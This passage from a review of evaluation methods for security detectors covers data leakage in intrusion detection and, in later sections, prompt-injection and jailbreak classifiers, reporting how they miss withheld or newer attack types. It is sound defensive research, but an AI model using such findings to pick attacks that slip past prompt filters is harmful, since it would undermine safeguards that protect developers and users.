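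Seven of the 18 studies clearly reported how researchers divided the data, three clearly addressed overlapping windows, and two clearly addressed thresholds. None reported a streaming evaluation, which feeds a detector a continuous flow of data, as in real use. Since most of these studies are surveys, the counts reflect how much attention reviewers pay to these matters, not how many detectors have inflated scores.

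Random splits also hide how quickly a detector notices an attack. If the training data contain windows from throughout a ten-minute attack, the test cannot show whether the detector would have recognised the first window. Scoring each window separately adds to the problem, because a detector that catches only the second half of the attack gets the same recall as one that catches only the first half, even though an operator would much prefer the earlier alarm.

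A small gap between random and temporal scores may also come from how a dataset was made. Only 15.7% of the 83 datasets were collected in operating environments, and most of the rest come from physical testbeds, emulations or simulations. Kampourakis and colleagues note that these may simplify background noise and the changes that maintenance causes. A detector can look stable on such data because laboratory conditions changed little.

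### Thresholds and checkpoints in provenance-based detection

Provenance-based intrusion detectors represent activity on a computer as a graph of processes (running programs), files and network connections. Many learn what normal activity looks like and give each process an anomaly score. In *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026) re-evaluated several of these detectors on four datasets from an exercise run by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

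Two choices can leak test information here even if the training data are all older than the test data. One is the checkpoint, the saved version of a model from a particular point in training. The other is the threshold above which an anomaly score raises an alarm. Choosing either by its results on the test period is test snooping. Guerra and colleagues avoided it as follows:

1. Reserve the final period for testing, and take training and validation data from the earlier period.
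2. Choose the checkpoint that best ranks attack processes above benign ones in the validation data.
3. Set the threshold to the highest score of any benign validation process.
4. Repeat with five random seeds and report the average.

They also switched off a step in Orthrus, one of the detectors, that clusters the test scores to decide which processes are anomalous. A deployed detector would not have all those scores in advance, and there might be no attack among them.

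Guerra and colleagues' results on the Theia dataset show how much the threshold can matter. Theseus, a model they built for the comparison, had an F1 of 0.251 with the validation threshold and 0.623 with a threshold 40% lower. They present the second figure as a sensitivity check, but a researcher who tuned on the test data would have reported it as the result.

The lower threshold would also have changed the ranking. An allowlist that flags any program whose name or path did not appear in training had the best F1 on all four datasets when the other detectors used validation thresholds. It scored 0.273 on Theia but only 0.006 to 0.107 on the other three. With test-set tuning, Theseus would have scored more than twice as high as the allowlist on Theia.

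A subtler leak can come from removing processes from the training data. Some processes that took part in an attack had also run during the earlier training period, and the labels don't record when they became malicious. Removing them would require knowledge of the later attack. It would also make them look unfamiliar in the test, which would raise their anomaly scores. Guerra and colleagues kept these processes in the training data.

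For detectors that learn only normal activity, a random split could raise or lower the score. The training data would include benign programs from the test period, which would reduce false alarms. But if records of the attack also entered the training data as normal activity, the detector would learn to ignore them. In malware classification, by contrast, labelled examples of a family in training generally help.

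Splitting these datasets by date also requires care. During the Theia recording, the experimenters changed the settings of the program that generated background activity, so Guerra and colleagues used only the final stable period. Splitting the data where the settings changed would have measured the effect of the experimenters' change. In another dataset, FiveDirections, about 7% of events are out of order and one gap lasts 8.5 days.

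### Prompt filters and unseen attack types

Some companies use a classifier to screen text before it reaches a language model. The classifier may check for jailbreaks, which are meant to make the model break its safety rules, or prompt injections, which are meant to make it follow an attacker's instructions instead of its developer's. Prompts are separate items, as apps are, but many are variations on a shared template.

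Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, tested a fine-tuned version of DeBERTa, a small language model, on a dataset of 5,441 synthetic prompts built from templates. On a random split, the classifier scored 100% in every run, and 70.1% of the held-back prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. When Akhi withheld three attack types from training, accuracy fell to 75.5%, compared with 66.0% for labelling every prompt in that test set as malicious.

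Unfamiliar attack types explain most of the loss on the stricter test, though it also uses new documents and new wording. The classifier caught every attack of two types it had trained on, even with new wording, but only 18.2% of the largest withheld type. Adding 24 examples of the withheld types to training raised the score on a test of those types from 66.7% to 96.5%. Ten samples of a malware family had a similar effect on DREBIN.

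*PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for the same task, places all paraphrases and altered versions of a source prompt in the same partition. This keeps near-copies from appearing on both sides of the split, much as time blocks do for sensor readings.

A prompt's source can also reveal its label. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts and trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of a language model as it processed each prompt. The classifier for one model had an AUC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, but 0.912 when Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time. Across four language models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

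Many of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a classifier can label their prompts by recognising which dataset they came from. A separate classifier could identify the dataset 96.6% of the time. However, the gap was also large on datasets that contain both classes, and removing 14 features that depended on particular datasets barely changed the AUC. Fomin therefore does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap. Some datasets may contain attacks unlike any in the others.

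The choice of test data can greatly change a detector's measured performance. Akhi and Fomin each tested the second version of ProtectAI's prompt-injection detector without retraining it. It caught 78.9% of the injections hidden inside documents in Akhi's dataset, but only 8% of the indirect injections in Fomin's collection.

Holding out a whole source from training gives a fair result only if that source has not influenced the detector in other ways. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) describes a test that excludes the held-out sources from training, feature design, model selection and threshold tuning.

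### Jailbreak detection over ten months

None of these prompt experiments splits its data by date, but *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) does. Its 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 benign ones date from February to December 2023. The researchers trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. The rise must therefore come from changes in the prompts.

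At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the fixed detector caught 95.8% of jailbreaks over the whole test period, while one retrained every week on human labels caught 99.7%. The fixed detector therefore missed about 14 times as many. Retraining also adds data, so some of the improvement may come from having more data rather than newer data. Piet and colleagues did not report a random split, so their results measure decay over time but not how much of it a random split would have hidden.

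The weekly detector did equally well when it had human labels for only the first month and then trained on its own predicted labels. Li and Bertino's similar method for Windows malware did not quite match training on true labels. Self-training may work better on jailbreaks because the ones in this dataset changed slowly. It was less reliable when it started from one week of human labels, catching 97.3% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.3%, compared with 99.8% for weekly retraining on human labels.

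The slow change is partly a result of how Piet and colleagues built the data. They simulated about 3,000 of the jailbreaks from only 76 templates, using each about 39 times on average. They dated each template from the day its popularity peaked on a website where users voted on jailbreaks, and sampled templates according to those votes. Each use contains a different harmful request, but a detector that has learned the template will recognise later uses. Real jailbreaks might change faster. In a test on prompts from two automated attack methods that were absent from the data, the weekly detector caught only 10% and 14% of those that had drawn a harmful response.

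### What carries over from malware

In all these fields, a random split can put close relatives of the test samples into training. Whether a split by date prevents this depends on how long the relatives keep appearing. A recorded attack ends, so a later test period with no overlapping windows usually contains no near-copies of the training samples. Malware families and jailbreak templates can circulate for months or years, so some relatives will appear on both sides of any date. That overlap is realistic, and removing it by withholding whole families or templates from training measures a harder task, detecting entirely new attacks.

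The size of the performance loss differs between domains. A fixed jailbreak detector still caught about 95% of jailbreaks after nine months, while some Android classifiers lost a quarter of their F1 in six months. The smart-grid detector lost more than a tenth of its score within minutes of recorded data. These figures depend on the attackers, the length of the record and how researchers collected it, so researchers cannot use a decay rate measured on malware to predict how quickly a prompt filter will degrade.

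Shortcuts based on the data's source carry over most directly to intrusion detection and prompt filtering. Android detectors learned to recognise apps from Google Play, the smart-grid detector may have learned to recognise its recording sessions, and prompt classifiers could identify which dataset a prompt came from. Splitting the data by date does not remove these shortcuts if each class still comes from its own source. Researchers can look for them by holding out a whole source that contains both classes, which requires collecting attacks and normal activity together in more than one place.
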